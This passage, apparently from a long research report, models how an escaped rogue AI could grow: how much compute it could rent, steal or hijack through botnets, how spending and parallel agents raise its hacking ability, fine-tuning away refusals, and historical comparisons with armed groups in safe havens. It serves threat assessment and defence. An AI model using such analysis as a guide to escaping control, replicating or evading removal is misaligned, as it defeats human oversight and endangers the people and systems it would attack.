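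Large sites are also hard to hide, which limits how much compute a rogue AI could own in one place. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Anyone looking for a rogue AI's own data centre could use the same methods. But they would probably miss a few servers in an ordinary warehouse. Satellite images also don't show who rents the chips inside a building, so they do little to limit how much compute a rogue AI could rent.

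### A ceiling that rises

All these ceilings rise with the stock of chips. A rogue population with 0.1% of the March 2026 stock could run about 2,500 copies of GLM-5.2. If the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the same share would support about 8,300 copies after one year and 27,000 after two. The population would then double every seven months without taking a larger share of the market.

In one of the earlier results, a population that starts with 100 units, doubles every four months and has a fixed ceiling of 50,000 never reaches 100,000. If the ceiling instead doubles every seven months, the population reaches 100,000 in about 40 months, almost as fast as with no ceiling.

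If the rogue copies double every four months and the stock of compute doubles every seven, the copies' share of the stock doubles about every nine months. A hundred copies of GLM-5.2 would have used 0.004% of the March total, and at that rate their share would take about six years to reach 1%.

Whether the share or the absolute number matters more depends on the kind of harm. If defenders run AI on the same growing stock, an attacker with a constant share may be no harder to fight than before. But the stock doubles every seven months, and the number of hospitals, power stations and people open to attack does not grow that fast, so the attacker would have more compute for each target.

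The stock may not keep growing so fast either. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026 is close to $1 trillion a year. In June it projected that the largest cloud companies' spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But better software has cut the compute needed for a given level of ability two- to threefold a year. If the stock and software efficiency both kept growing at their recent rates, a fixed share of the world's compute would support 6.6 to 10 times as many equally able copies each year, so the number of copies would double about every four months.

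The chip stock also provides a check on Ånestrand's scenario of 1.7 million rogue AIs in mid-2027. If each needed its own server with eight H100s, they would use 13.6 million chips. That is more than twice what the five leading developers used at the end of 2025, and about 15% of the stock expected by mid-2027 on the present trend. It is hard to imagine a population that large going unnoticed. If each used one chip, or several shared a server, they would need 2% of the stock or less. That is much easier to believe, but renting the chips would still cost billions of dollars a year.

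### Ceilings by source

The table uses the March 2026 stock of chips. Each ceiling is proportional to the share of chips a rogue AI could get, and those shares are guesses. Some rows overlap, because thieves and tenants would compete for the same chips. On these guesses, rented chips account for almost four fifths of the GLM-5.2 copies and about three fifths of the small ones, so the most important defences are identity checks and removal by the companies that own the chips.

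| Source and assumed share | Copies of GLM-5.2 | Copies of a 27-billion-weight model | Does hardening lower it? | Do identity checks? | Does removal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented from the five largest owners, 0.1% of their chips | 1,800 | 14,000 | Only through income | Yes | Yes, quickly |
| Rented elsewhere, 1% of all other chips | 7,300 | 59,000 | Only through income | Yes, if most providers apply them | Yes, one provider at a time |
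| Stolen cloud accounts, 0.1% of all chips | 2,500 | 20,000 | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Graphics cards bought for $30 million | Too slow if scattered | 10,000 | Only through income | Hardly | Yes, once somebody finds them |
| Gaming PCs, from a botnet of two million | Too slow | 13,000 | Yes | No | Yes, by cleaning or quarantine |
| One million TV boxes | Too slow | About 870 at normal speed, using Gemma 4 26B | Yes | No | Yes, by quarantine, but slowly |

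## Whether money and compute make the agent more capable

The ceilings above limit how many copies a rogue AI can run, but not how capable each copy is. A large population of mediocre copies would be more of a nuisance than a takeover threat. A rogue AI with money and chips could try to become more capable by putting more copies or computing time on each problem, improving its software and fine-tuning its model, training a new model, or waiting for a developer to release a better one.

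### More copies and longer thinking

AISI tests how far models get in a 32-step cyberattack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack spans about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that models got further with more tokens, up to the largest budget it tested, 100 million. With that budget, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed about 22 steps on average, according to The Decoder.

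In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka describe these gains as roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps. The table shows this for a hypothetical model that gains five steps per tenfold increase. It uses GLM-5.2's price of about $46 per 100 million tokens, from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Tokens | Steps completed | Cost |
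| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 10 | $0.46 |
| 10 million | 15 | $4.60 |
| 100 million | 20 | $46 |
| 1 billion | 25 | $460 |
| 10 billion | 30 | $4,600 |

The first five extra steps cost about $4, and the last five cost more than $4,000. Exponential growth in spending therefore produces only steady gains in ability. If a rogue AI's income doubled every four months, that income would grow tenfold in about 13 months, so this model would gain five steps in that time.

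At these prices, a rogue AI could afford far more tokens than AISI tested, but spending more doesn't help every model. The Decoder reports that older models such as GPT-4o stop improving early, while the newest ones keep improving steeply past a million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

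The tests also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the only downside of a longer attack was the money spent on it. On a monitored network, every further action gives defenders another chance to notice. If each 10 million tokens of an attack carries a 10% risk of being noticed, an attack that uses 100 million tokens goes unnoticed about 35% of the time, and one that uses a billion is almost always noticed.

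Running more agents at once has similar diminishing returns. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave groups of agents six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch without internet access. All the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol. On the five hardest tasks in a set of 200, the rebuilt programs passed an average of 19.3% of tests with one agent, 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128.

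The researchers used 1,024 agents on only one of the five tasks, a document converter called pandoc. One agent scored 33.9%, 128 agents scored 50.9% and 1,024 scored 55.1%. The score rose about 8 points per tenfold increase in agents up to 128, but only 4.6 points per tenfold increase after that.

More agents also worked faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, while 32 agents needed an hour and eight agents needed an hour and a half. Speed could matter more to an attacker than the final score, because defenders have much less time to react to an intruder that finishes in a third of the time.

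Breaking into software is a different task from rebuilding it. Crawley and Tanaka's fits to OpenAI's results are weak evidence, but they suggest that doubling the number of agents cuts the failure rate by 2% to 5% on a test of writing exploits and by 8% to 20% on a test of difficult web searches. If the difference is real, a large population of agents would help a rogue AI more with finding information than with breaking into machines.

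### Better software and fine-tuning

A rogue AI could rewrite the software around its model at little cost. The agents in *Agensh*, for example, choose their own tasks and post confirmed facts and failed approaches where all the others can read them, so they need no coordinating agent, which could become a bottleneck. Zhan and colleagues have published the code, so a rogue AI would not have to invent the method. The notes that helped later copies in Anthropic's test of cheap devices are a simpler version of these shared posts.

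Current models are also fairly good at improving software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that models generally beat people who get 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. It suggests that AI may help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a model run faster. Such gains can run out quickly. If a program already gets half the possible speed out of a chip, the best rewrite can only double its speed, which is worth one and a half steps in the table above.

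Fine-tuning means training a model further on selected examples. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each weight the model uses. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the estimates here assume it achieves 40% of that. If GLM-5.2 uses about 42 billion weights per token, as the figures for GLM-5 imply, then fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take about 175 chip-hours, which would cost $350 to $700 at $2 to $4 an hour.

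The gain from training is clearest when it removes refusals. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was nearly three times as high when refusals were left out. A rogue AI that used such a model for its helpers could get that gain by training away the refusals, without making the helpers any more skilled.

Teaching a model new skills requires good examples, which are harder to get than chips. A rogue AI could train on records of its own successful break-ins, or let the model attempt many attacks and reinforce what works. Ten thousand attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost about $460,000 at GLM-5.2's price. Practising on real companies would set off alarms, so the agent would have to build its own realistic networks. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI systems could help design such training environments, but people are only beginning to learn how to build good ones.

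### Training a new frontier model

Epoch AI estimates how many operations developers used to train some recent models. The table converts three of these estimates into rent and time, using the same H100 assumptions as above. It also assumes that a good gaming card does a twelfth of an H100's work and, following Anthropic's comparison, that the two million TV boxes together do the work of 40 H100s.

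| Model | Operations | Rent at $2–$4 an hour | 10,000 H100s in one data centre | 13,000 gaming PCs | Two million TV boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8–16 million | 17 days | 5 months | 11 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $90–180 million | 6 months | 5 years | 130 years |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $0.7–1.4 billion | 4 years | 37 years | 990 years |

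Compute is a poor guide to quality. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 are within three points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, although Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

The rent covers only the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final runs and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A rogue AI that followed a published recipe would need fewer experiments. But if it needed as many as OpenAI, a model like Kimi K2.5 would cost $80 million to $160 million. All the ransoms that Chainalysis counted in 2025 would pay for five to ten such projects.

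The times for gaming PCs and TV boxes assume that the machines exchange data instantly, which they can't. During training, machines have to share what each has learned. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, so one exchange for a model that size, at a byte per weight, is 744 gigabytes. A data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second moves that in 15 seconds, but a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second takes more than three days.

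Engineers can reduce this traffic by compressing the updates and letting each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. Cutting it a thousandfold would shrink the three days to five minutes. But each site then has to hold the whole model, and training takes much more memory than running a model because the machines also store intermediate results. At eight bytes per weight, a model of this size needs about six terabytes, the memory of 75 H100s.

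Scattered training may therefore work across rented servers at several cloud companies, if each company rents the AI at least 75 H100s. It is much less promising on hijacked PCs, because about 250 gaming cards would have to share each copy of the model. If each PC stayed on for four hours at a time, one would drop out almost every minute. A model with 27 billion weights would need only nine cards per copy, so a rogue AI could plausibly train small models on hidden hardware.

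A rogue AI would have little reason to train its own model while developers give away models of the same size. It can also download Kimi K2.5 for free instead of paying $8 million or more to train an equivalent model. Training makes sense only if the result is better than the best open-weight model, and the cost of training the best models keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year.

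### Waiting for better open-weight models

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Estimates for cyberattack skills are mostly longer:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
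| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber skills | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its July results suggest the gap was closing. Epoch AI's October estimate makes that less certain, although the two groups use different tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

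A delay of half a year is short compared with what an agent could achieve by spending more. With the same 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed about 22 steps of the simulated attack, whereas GLM-5.2 stalled after 11. Even if GLM-5.2 had not stalled, it would have needed about 160 times as many tokens to gain another 11 steps, at a rate of five steps for each tenfold increase in tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded that trend.

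A rogue AI on ordinary hardware would have to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within about a year. A rogue AI that escaped with the weights of a leading closed model would start ahead of every open-weight model and lose that lead in four to seven months unless it improved itself.

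Waiting for better models costs almost nothing, but the agent can't control whether developers keep releasing the weights of their best ones. Switching models is also a problem for an agent with goals of its own, because the new model may not share them. The agent could pass its goals on through instructions and fine-tuning, but it couldn't be sure that the new model would follow them.

### Whether improvement can sustain itself

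The most worrying possibility is that a more capable AI does better AI research, which makes it more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop can keep accelerating without more people, more chips or any other outside input. They call the result a self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

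The return to research is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, or 6.5 points per natural-log unit. The third factor is the fractional increase in research effort from each additional ECI point. The product of the three exceeds 1 only if that increase is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

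To see why 15% is the threshold, suppose a model improves by one point. If this raises research effort by 15%, methods become 15% more efficient and the next model gains about one more point, so the process keeps going. If it raises effort by only 9%, the next gain is a little under 0.6 points, the one after that is about a third of a point, and the gains shrink toward zero, adding up to about 2.4 points including the first.

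Cunningham and colleagues estimate 9% per point by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, a 16-point gain would have made them more than nine times as productive. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be strengthening.

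The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and the engineers' work is only one input to research, alongside experiments. If that work accounts for a third of research effort, the gain to research is about 3% per point.

The 15% threshold may also be too high. In one estimate that the paper cites, efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and an estimate of 9% would exceed it. The conclusion is the best available estimate, but better data on a few numbers that AI companies have not published could change it.

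Evidence from AI laboratories suggests that the loop is getting stronger. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its products and systems. Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

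These numbers measure the laboratories' use of AI more directly than the speedup in their research. Eight times as much code does not necessarily lead to eight times as many discoveries, and technical workers in a wider survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic says that AI systems do not yet design and build their successors without people. Nolan also notes that some observers question the timing of the company's warning, because it had filed for a stock market listing the week before. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gives a 60% chance that a system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028.

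Even if the loop becomes self-sustaining at a leading company, a rogue AI would find it harder to join. OpenAI uses about 85 times as many chips as 2,500 copies of GLM-5.2 would need. If progress depends on experiments, the agent would have to wait for chips to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an economic loop where better AI earns more money, which buys more compute. A rogue AI's compute could grow through that loop only as fast as its income.

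A rogue AI could still benefit if progress sped up only in some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think progress may speed up first in work whose results a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. Much of hacking is work of this kind, since a computer can check whether an exploit succeeds. An agent could therefore become much better at breaking into computers without getting much better at persuading people or running a business.

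They expect AI progress to come in spurts, because AI will help with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose a task takes 100 hours, split equally between two steps, and AI makes one of them ten times faster. The total falls to 55 hours. Making that step a hundred times faster only cuts the total to 50.5, so progress nearly stops until AI can speed up the other step.

### When the defenders improve too

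Defenders can use the same models, and they have far more chips. At the end of 2025, the five leading AI developers used roughly 300 times as many as those 2,500 copies would need. With logarithmic returns, however, a 300-fold advantage amounts to only about two and a half tenfold increases, worth 12 steps of the simulated attack in the earlier example. Most of those chips also do other work.

An agent can't catch up quickly by growing, either. At the growth rates assumed earlier, its share of the world's compute doubles about every nine months, so a 300-fold gap would take more than six years to close. Over that period, how soon the defenders adopt new models matters more than how many chips they own.

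AISI describes the open-weight lag as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models before attackers have equally good open ones. Suppose that the lag is six months and that the length of the cyberattack tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every 4.7 months. A company that takes two months to adopt each new model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the attacker can. A company that takes a year is six months behind the attacker, who can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the company can.

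Hugging Face was quick to adopt AI for defence, using GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Both can be right, since a defence that works at Hugging Face protects a hospital only after the hospital has installed it.

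AI also makes slow patching more dangerous. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had made public but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to click once. Publishing a fix early helps attackers because it reveals the flaw. Developers can remove this advantage by sending users the fix before they publish it, which takes no extra compute.

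## Armed groups in safe havens: a historical comparison

No known AI system has had years outside human control to build up its strength, but several armed groups have built up theirs for years in territory where governments left them alone. The governments could not reach them, hoped to negotiate with them or did not think the danger justified a war. These groups are a poor guide to how fast software would spread, but they are better evidence on whether an attacker that nobody pursues usually grows, and on what stops it.

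*The Ecology of Terror Defense* (Keohane and Zeckhauser, 2003) makes an argument about terrorism that closely resembles the one about rogue AI. It treats a group's money, weapons, skills, recruits and supporters as a stock of capacity, much as environmental economists treat accumulated pollution. A government can reduce the stock directly, for example by invading the group's base, or slow the flow of new capacity by blocking donations. It can also prevent attacks by searching airline passengers, and reduce their effects by stockpiling antibiotics. The last two are hardening and absorption, and Keohane and Zeckhauser point out that they leave the group's capacity unchanged.

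In their model, the stock rises by a steady amount on average, with random ups and downs. This is slower than the exponential growth in Crawley and Tanaka's equation, but the model also assumes that damage rises faster than the stock. If damage rose with the square of the stock, a society that doubled the damage it could absorb would gain only 41% more time. They recommend constant pressure on the flow and occasional large operations against the stock, because an invasion costs nearly as much against a few camps as against many.

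The model can't settle whether groups grow when left alone, because Keohane and Zeckhauser assume that they do.

### Sanctuary and the outcome of insurgencies

*How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010), a study from the American research organisation RAND, compared 89 insurgencies. The researchers judged how each one ended and whether the insurgents had a sanctuary where they could train, rest and organise. A sanctuary is voluntary if the host state lets the insurgents stay, and involuntary if the state doesn't want them but can't keep them out.

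| Outcome | No sanctuary | Involuntary sanctuary | Voluntary sanctuary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government won | 13 | 3 | 12 |
| Insurgents won | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Mixed | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Ongoing or unclear | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Insurgents' share of clear wins | 19% | 50% | 63% |

The gap between 19% and 63% is about twice as large as Connable and Libicki consider necessary to rule out chance. The 50% figure for involuntary sanctuary means little, because only six of those wars had a clear winner.

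Sanctuary may matter partly because a state that shelters a group tends to help it in other ways. About half of the groups with involuntary sanctuary had little or no outside support. Insurgents without a sponsor won only three of the 21 wars with a clear winner. According to RAND's summary of the study, insurgents with a state sponsor won twice as often as they lost, but those whose sponsor withdrew completely lost four times as often as they won.

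Greece is the clearest example. From 1945 the communist insurgents trained and resupplied in Yugoslavia, and their numbers grew until the middle of 1948. When the army drove them out of the mountains, they crossed the border, regrouped and returned. In July 1949 Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, closed the border after a political quarrel, and the war was over by the end of the year. The insurgents also lost because the Greek army had roughly doubled to nearly 200,000 soldiers and had a better commander, and because they had started to hold ground against it, which suited the army.

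The study counts victories, which are a loose measure of growth. In the summer of 1958 Fidel Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters against a Cuban army of 30,000 to 40,000, and he won within months because the army collapsed. Survival is also a loose measure, since the median insurgency in the study lasted ten years but governments won more often in the longer ones.

Research on the length of wars runs into the same difficulty, because a long war could mean that a group was growing or that it was too weak to win but hidden well enough to avoid defeat. Salehyan, in *Transnational Rebels*, argues that rebels organise abroad because a state's power to repress them stops at its border. He therefore expects foreign bases to make civil wars more likely to begin and to continue. *How Rebels' Goals Affect the Provision and Impact of Military Support*, a dissertation on foreign sponsors, found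 that outside support prolonged wars only for certain combinations of rebel goals, level of support and sponsor strength. Rebels who wanted to take over the central government fought longer if they had intensive support from a state stronger than their own. Separatists fought longer if they had limited support from a state about as strong as their own.

### Four groups with a haven

Estimates of armed groups' strength are rough, and many come from their enemies. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks of 2001, published the numbers for al-Qaeda's trainees and budget. The CIA estimated Islamic State's size in 2014, and the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation in London estimated its income.

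| Group and haven | People | Money | Territory | What ended the haven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, 1996–2001 | 10,000–20,000 trained in camps that it supported; probably a few hundred sworn members | About $30 million a year | Camps on land held by the Taliban, who came to control about 90% of the country | US-led invasion, October 2001 |
| FARC in Colombia, 1998–2002 | About 15,000 fighters at the start, 17,000–21,000 at the end | Several hundred million dollars a year from drugs, kidnapping and extortion | A zone of 42,000 square kilometres, about the size of Switzerland | The army retook the zone, February 2002 |
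| Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, 2012–2014 | About 1,000 fighters at the end of 2011, 2,500 in late 2012, 20,000–31,500 in September 2014 | $1–1.9 billion in 2014 | From almost none to about 100,000 square kilometres | Bombing from August 2014, then a ground war until 2019 |
| Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK) in Iraq, 1986–2003 | About 7,000 in 1988, 3,800 in 2003 | Support from the Iraqi government | Bases that Iraq provided | US forces disarmed it in 2003 |

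Al-Qaeda became more dangerous much faster than it became richer. Its bombs at two American embassies in August 1998 killed 224 people. The United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda's camps two weeks later, but the camps stayed in use. In September 2001, al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people in an attack that cost $400,000 to $500,000, less than 2% of its annual budget. Keohane and Zeckhauser use the same comparison to support their assumption that damage grows faster than resources. The haven mainly gave al-Qaeda time, since the plot took about two and a half years from approval to attack.

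Al-Qaeda, however, got nearly all its money from donors and did not reinvest its earnings. It paid the Taliban $10 million to $20 million a year. The Taliban lost Afghanistan in 2001 but recovered across the border in Pakistan, and by 2006 they were strong enough to seize several districts in southern Afghanistan.

The FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army, received its zone as a gesture to start peace talks. It used the zone to train and to hold hostages. Its numbers grew by 13% to 40% in a little over three years, a doubling time of roughly seven to 18 years. It had been growing since the 1980s without a zone, so the zone may have added little to its growth.

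After the talks collapsed, Colombia expanded its army with American help, and within about a decade the FARC had lost more than half its fighters. The roughly 7,000 who remained disarmed under a peace agreement signed in 2016. In Connable and Libicki's view, strong insurgents in both Colombia and Sri Lanka provoked governments into fighting harder. The Tamil Tigers won semi-autonomous rule over part of Sri Lanka in 2002 and kept attacking. By 2009 the army had destroyed their military wing. In the growth equation, this response corresponds to a loss rate that rises with the size of the population.

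Of the four groups, Islamic State comes closest to a reinvestment loop. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, shared control of Fallujah in 2004 and thrived in the surrounding province until early 2007. American troops and local tribal militias then drove it out within about a year, but Connable and Libicki report that many of its fighters moved to Mosul and nearby areas and were still active there in 2009. American troops left Iraq at the end of 2011. By September 2014 the group had grown 20- to 30-fold, doubling about every seven months, and Mosul was the largest city it held.

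The Islamic State grew by raiding prisons to free its members, taking in other rebel groups, capturing weapons and taxing the people it ruled, so each conquest helped it make the next. But the civil war in Syria and the anger of many Sunni Arabs at the Iraqi government also brought it recruits, so the lack of American pressure doesn't fully explain its growth. The Iraqi army was still fighting it, though badly.

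The MEK, an Iranian opposition group, had a haven in Iraq but did not grow. Saddam Hussein gave it bases, money and heavy weapons. It invaded Iran in July 1988 with about 7,000 fighters, lost many of them and never recovered, although it spent another 15 years under Iraqi protection. Most Iranians regarded it as a traitor for siding with Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War, so it could hardly recruit at home, and the haven did not supply new members.

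These cases exaggerate how often havens lead to growth, because al-Qaeda, the FARC and Islamic State are famous for having become dangerous. RAND's 89 insurgencies are a fairer sample, in which insurgents with voluntary sanctuary lost 12 of their 32 wars that had a clear winner.

### How terrorist groups end

In *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), also for RAND, Jones and Libicki studied all 648 terrorist groups they could identify between 1968 and 2006. Of these, 268 had ended, and the rest had splintered or were still active.

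| How the group ended | Share of the 268 | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It joined the political process | 43% | 115 |
| Police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members | 40% | 107 |
| It achieved its goals | 10% | 27 |
| Military force defeated it | 7% | 19 |

Police and soldiers together ended 47% of the groups, and police ended almost six times as many as soldiers. Among the groups that did not enter politics, police and soldiers ended more than four out of five. These percentages do not show how often groups would have survived if nobody had pursued them. The categories add up to 100%, so none covers groups that ran out of money or recruits. A group that was already failing when the police arrested its leaders would count as a success for the police.

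Jones and Libicki recommended basing American policy against al-Qaeda on policing and intelligence, and thought there was no battlefield solution. They also found that the largest groups lasted longer and achieved their goals more often than the smallest. Their size may have protected them, or wider support may have made them both larger and harder to defeat.

### Arrests, killings and recruitment

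Arresting or killing a group's members can also bring it new recruits. Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues (2005) tested this in *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?*, using data on three years of attacks during the second Palestinian uprising. They assumed that the rate of bombings depends on a "terror stock", the number of people available to plan and carry them out. Recruitment adds to this stock, and arrests and killings reduce it.

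In an invented example, an armed group has 100 members and carries out one bombing a month for every 20 members, or five a month. If police arrest ten members and nobody joins, the group shrinks to 90 and the rate falls to 4.5. If the army instead kills ten members and each death leads two other people to join, the group grows to 110 and the rate rises to 5.5. Killing members shrinks the group only if each death leads to fewer than one new recruit on average.

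In the real data, bombings increased until March 2002 and then fell steeply until the end of 2003. When Kaplan and colleagues fitted the model, they estimated that enough people were recruited after the killing of a suspected terrorist to raise the rate of bombings. They were surprised to find no such association for the deaths of Palestinian civilians. They attributed the decline more to preventive arrests than to killings.

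Kaplan and colleagues inferred recruitment from changes in the number of bombings, not from a count of recruits, so anything else that raised bombings after a killing would look like recruitment. Israel may also have killed more suspects when it expected more attacks. The decline in bombings is hard to interpret because arrests rose while much else was changing. The Israeli army moved back into the cities of the West Bank in the spring of 2002, and soon afterwards Israel began to build a barrier.

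*Tactical Prevention of Suicide Bombings in Israel*, a follow-up study of monthly data from 2001 to 2003, again linked arrests to fewer bombings and killings to more bombings. It also found limited evidence that Israel intercepted a larger share of bombers when it expected more attacks, which could cap the rate of successful bombings.

Other analyses of the same uprising disagree about the effect of the killings. Hafez and Hatfield (2006), in *Do Targeted Assassinations Work?*, found that they neither raised nor lowered Palestinian violence. Jaeger and Paserman (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come?*, found that killing leaders reduced actual violence. The violence Palestinian groups intended rose with the number of killings when there were few and fell when there were many. Kirchofer, in *Targeted Killings and Compellence*, argues that a long campaign can coerce a group because losing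 so many leaders threatens its cause. Given these mixed results, a backlash from killings is possible but not established.

If some tactics provoke recruitment and others don't, the best choice may depend on the size of the group. Caulkins, Grass and Feichtinger call the first kind "fire" and the second "water". Their mathematical model has two steady states, one with the group nearly eradicated and one with many terrorists. In the model, water is almost always worth using, but fire can be better avoided when the group is below a certain size. The two states resemble the outcomes below and above the critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's model.

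Lehrke and Schomaker found that drone strikes seemed counterproductive and secretly capturing suspects abroad seemed effective, but that stronger defences had a far larger effect and reduced the number of attacks in the West. This is good evidence that stronger defences prevent damage, but weaker evidence that they shrink the attacker, because a group that carries out fewer attacks in the West may still be recruiting or attacking elsewhere.

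### What carries over to copies of an AI

A haven helps an armed group mainly by letting it train, plan and rebuild without interruption, and it could do the same for a rogue AI. The AI could practise attacks on simulated company networks, as al-Qaeda's recruits practised in camps, and spend months preparing one large theft.

A cloud provider or government that knew about the AI and let it keep running would be the equivalent of a voluntary sanctuary. A botnet of hijacked TV boxes is more like an involuntary sanctuary in remote mountains, where the group is hard to reach but short of supplies. Connable and Libicki's results suggest that voluntary sanctuary is much more valuable, and that closing it can be decisive. Tito could close the Yugoslav border with one decision, but chips outside the five largest owners belong to many companies in many countries.

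The comparison fails most clearly on speed. Training 10,000 to 20,000 people in five years means 2,000 to 4,000 a year, and only a small fraction of them joined al-Qaeda. A copy of a model is fully trained when it starts. Islamic State, the fastest-growing of the four groups, doubled every seven months, and at that rate would need almost four years to grow a hundredfold. A population that doubled every four days, the slow end of the estimate for a small model on cheap devices, would need less than a month if it lost no copies. Governments took two or three years to act against Islamic State, which would be too slow against such a population.

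*Understanding Terrorist Organizations with a Dynamic Model* (2008) assumes that only the supply of people limits a group's growth, not money or weapons. Nearly the opposite is true of a rogue AI, which has no shortage of recruits but needs hardware for each copy. A server that can run GLM-5.2 costs about $280,000 a year to rent, so al-Qaeda's whole budget would have paid for only about 107 copies. Islamic State's income in 2014 would have paid for roughly 3,500 to 6,700, many fewer than the number of fighters it had. A rogue AI would also lose its rented servers when it stopped paying for them, whereas fighters can live on little and carry on for a while without pay.

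More terrorist groups ended through politics than in any other way, but there is no obvious equivalent for a rogue AI. Groups with narrow goals were the most likely to end this way, because a government could grant part of what they wanted. The closest thing to such a settlement is Dean Ball's suggestion that escaped agents should earn more from honest work than from crime. That could work with an agent that mainly needs money for compute, but not with one whose goal conflicts with human control. A government would also need some assurance that every copy of the agent would keep to the agreement.

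The backlash that Kaplan and colleagues estimated should be much weaker when the target is a rogue AI, since its copies are presumably already multiplying as fast as they can, and deleting one gives the others no new reason to make more. People could still react, however. Shutting down whole data centres would harm their lawful customers, and anger at the authorities might make some of them less willing to report a suspicious tenant. In RAND's cases, more information from the public was one sign that an insurgency was declining.

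The distinction between arrest and killing may carry over to rogue AI in another form. A prisoner can tell the police about others, and the British used informants extensively to weaken the IRA in Northern Ireland. Seizing a rogue copy's server intact could give investigators its passwords, payment records and contacts with other copies, which would be lost if the copy were deleted. If the copies coordinate closely, one seized server could lead investigators to many more.

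Armed groups and botnets have both recovered after defeats. Peru defeated the Shining Path guerrillas in 1992, and they re-emerged ten years later. Connable and Libicki blame the government's failure to deal with the grievances behind the movement. A rogue AI could return without any such grievance if just one of the dormant copies that Gruetzemacher warns about were restarted. Unless defenders found every copy, they would have to maintain conditions in which one restarted years later could not spread.

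## Expert assessments of removal and of the time available

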